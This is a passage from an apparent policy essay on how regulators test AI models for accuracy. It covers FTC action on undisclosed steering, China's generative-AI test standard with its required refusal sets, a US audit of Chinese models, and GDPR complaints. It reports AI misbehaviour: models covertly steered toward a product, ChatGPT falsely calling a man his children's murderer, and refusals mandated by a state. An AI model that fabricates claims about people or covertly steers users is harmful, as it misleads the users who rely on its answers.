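EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, disputes the claim about state laws. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a company that adjusts its hiring tool to comply with Colorado law is doing what its customers already assume. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people wanted companies that use AI for decisions on jobs, loans and housing to prove that the AI doesn't discriminate. It also argues that only Congress can override state laws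 in this way, and that Congress has repeatedly declined to.

The FTC's own disclosure rule weakens its claim further. If a company can avoid deception by telling customers about an adjustment, it can obey both Colorado's law and the FTC. ICLE, a critic of state AI laws, knows of none that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC. The FTC might answer that such notices are hard to write. Arnold & Porter find it unclear, for instance, whether a company could simply state that its system's outputs comply with anti-discrimination law.

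### Steering compared with error

The FTC's best reply to the charge of policing truth is that it targets undisclosed steering, not error. It would not need to know which painkiller works faster to act against the pharmacy chain. It could compare the advertisement, which promises impartial advice, with the chain's instructions to its developers to favour one brand. This resembles an honesty test, except that the FTC would look for what the company intended, not what the model believes. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products are not exempt from the ordinary law on deception.

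The reply works well when a company has a plain commercial motive and a document records it. It works less well for the cases the FTC emphasises, because accusing a company of suppressing accuracy requires a standard of accuracy.

A hypothetical hiring tool learned from ten years of decisions by managers who often turned down women who would have done the job well. It agrees with the managers on 90 out of 100 applicants. After the developer adjusts it to reject fewer women, it agrees on only 80. The adjustment makes the tool less accurate if accuracy is measured against the managers' decisions, but may make it more accurate if accuracy is measured against how well applicants would have done the job. The FTC has to choose one of these standards before it can accuse the developer of suppressing accuracy, and Colorado and Washington disagree about which to choose.

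The digital rights groups make a similar distinction. They consider accuracy a clear idea for a system that diagnoses disease from labelled images, and a less clear one for a system that evaluates job applicants. They call it incoherent for a language model as a whole, though they accept that individual facts in its answers can be right or wrong. Their objection therefore applies to a general verdict that a model is "accurate", but not to a test of separate, checkable statements, such as those about doses.

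PPC Land also notes that the FTC doesn't say where routine safety training ends and forbidden steering begins. A model that declines to tell a poisoner how much syrup to use is also following an aim the user didn't request.

### Checking what companies claim

Most of these critics accept that the government may check a company's specific claims about its product. The FTC has done so for years. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general text had found an accuracy of 53%. The case depended on having correct answers to test against, but these were uncontroversial because the testers knew which texts a machine had written.

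The digital rights groups suggest using benchmarks as evidence for claims that companies already choose to make. They don't think benchmarks are reliable enough yet for the government to require every company to publish scores. They prefer rules that make companies disclose facts, such as the sources of their training data or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model). In one 2026 study, 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of system prompts. A published prompt would reveal an instruction to praise the expensive brand, but not a preference that the company had trained into the model.

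EPIC points to an FTC case that went beyond advertising. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the FTC found that this had caused substantial injury to consumers, "especially to Black, Asian, Latino, and women consumers". The FTC complained, among other things, that Rite Aid had failed to test the accuracy of the matches. It treated this failure as a wrong in itself because the errors foreseeably hurt people. That precedent would cover a wrong dose better than the 2026 proposal does.

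### China's retreat from "true and accurate"

In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules that directly required content produced by generative AI to be "true and accurate". No developer could have complied, since every language model makes mistakes. The final rules, which took effect that August, only require companies to take effective measures to make the content more accurate and reliable.

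Both versions also required content to uphold "core socialist values", and that duty did not soften in the same way.

A 2024 technical standard set a test for compliance with the rules, and a national standard with much the same structure took effect in November 2025. The 2024 standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Human reviewers assess the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. Companies run the test themselves or hire an assessor, and they give the results to the regulator when they register a service.

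The standard lists factual inaccuracy among its 31 risks, but only for services with high safety needs, such as medical information. It describes an inaccurate answer as one that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or "mainstream" understanding. Scientific common sense and mainstream understanding usually agree on drug doses, but on political questions, the mainstream in China is whatever the state permits people to publish.

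The question bank gives inaccuracy lower priority than political risks and discrimination. It needs at least 50 questions for each political risk and each kind of discrimination, but only 20 for inaccuracy. If a medical chatbot's bank contains 2,000 questions and 20 of them concern inaccuracy, a random draw of 1,000 will include about ten. Getting all ten wrong would lower the chatbot's score by only one percentage point. Even a perfect result on all 20 would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%.

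One part of the standard is better designed than many Western tests. It requires a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Some of these questions are about Chinese politics and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question on those subjects. But the standard also requires a set of questions that the model must refuse at least 95% of the time, and the state decides which political questions belong in each set.

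### An American test for Chinese official stories

The United States tests some of the same models for the opposite fault. In July 2025 the White House directed the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. That autumn the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

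The result is useful to an American buyer and believable, given what Chinese law requires. But a model may be unable to satisfy both governments. If a user asks whether Chinese troops killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, a truthful answer would pass the American test and very likely fail the Chinese one.

It is an established fact that they did, so one of the two governments is wrong. Other questions about the same events are harder to grade. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to several thousand, so a tester who accepted only one figure would be taking a side in a dispute among historians. Whether Taiwan should ever unite with the mainland isn't a question of fact.

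The centre gave the same questions to American and Chinese models, which makes the comparison fairer, but questions about one government's claims don't test whether a model repeats another's. An independent tester could write similar questions about false claims by American, British or Russian officials and put all of them to every model. A body that answers to one of those governments would find this difficult, which is a reason to have someone else test models on political questions.

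### When the answer is about a person

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) avoids much of this trouble by covering only information about people. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase what is wrong. Anyone can demand a correction to data about themselves.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rights against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority about the man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his own children. The story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home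 town, which made it more believable to anyone who knew him.

A birth certificate or a court record settles either complaint, so neither requires a government body to decide what is true. The person with the strongest interest in the answer can supply the evidence.

Europe's data protection authorities have also taken a stricter view of warnings than American courts and commentators tend to. A taskforce of these authorities concluded in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT that telling users about possible errors is helpful but doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy. In the United States, a warning helped OpenAI win the defamation case in Georgia over an invented embezzlement charge.

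The European approach has two limits as a template for testing. It depends on complaints, so it begins only after a model has made a false statement, and many people will never learn what a chatbot tells others about them. The duty also covers only personal data, so it doesn't help the parent who asks about a dose of paracetamol.

### Facts, disputes and values

These rules go wrong most often when they treat every question as the same kind. A public tester could separate three kinds and grade each of them differently:

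| Kind of question | Examples | What a public tester could grade |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | The NHS dose for a two-year-old; a person's date of birth | Whether the answer is right |
| Contested fact | The maximum daily dose per kilogram; the number of deaths in Beijing in 1989 | Whether the answer gives the range of serious estimates, reports its sources correctly and admits the disagreement |
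| Value judgement | Whether a hiring tool should correct for past discrimination; whether Taiwan should unite with the mainland | The factual claims within the answer, but not its conclusion |

For value judgements, a tester can also check for even treatment without an answer key. M-26-04 mentions one such method, writing pairs of prompts on political topics. Testers might ask for the best case for a higher petrol tax, then the best case against it, and see whether the model argues one side fully but refuses or lectures on the other.

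Testing for even-handedness gives misleading results if testers apply it to settled facts. Paracetamol can damage the liver, but a model that generated equally strong arguments for and against that claim would still count as even-handed.

Deciding which questions are settled is itself a judgement, and a government could deliberately list a contested claim as settled or a settled one as contested. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, although large studies had found no link. A tester who relied only on that agency for the answer key would have had to change the marking without any new research to justify it.

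Testers can make this harder by taking each answer from more than one institution, preferably in more than one country, and dropping a question from the settled list when the sources disagree. They can also publish the reason for each classification and let developers challenge it, while keeping the exact wording of the test questions secret. And they can concentrate on questions where a wrong answer could injure someone.

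This doesn't remove politics altogether. Vaccine safety is a medical question with serious consequences for children, and some governments dispute the answer. If testers left it out to avoid a quarrel, politicians could remove any question from the test by objecting to it. Agreement between independent medical bodies is a better criterion for including a question than the absence of political controversy, even though a public tester will sometimes have to mark its own government's claim as wrong.
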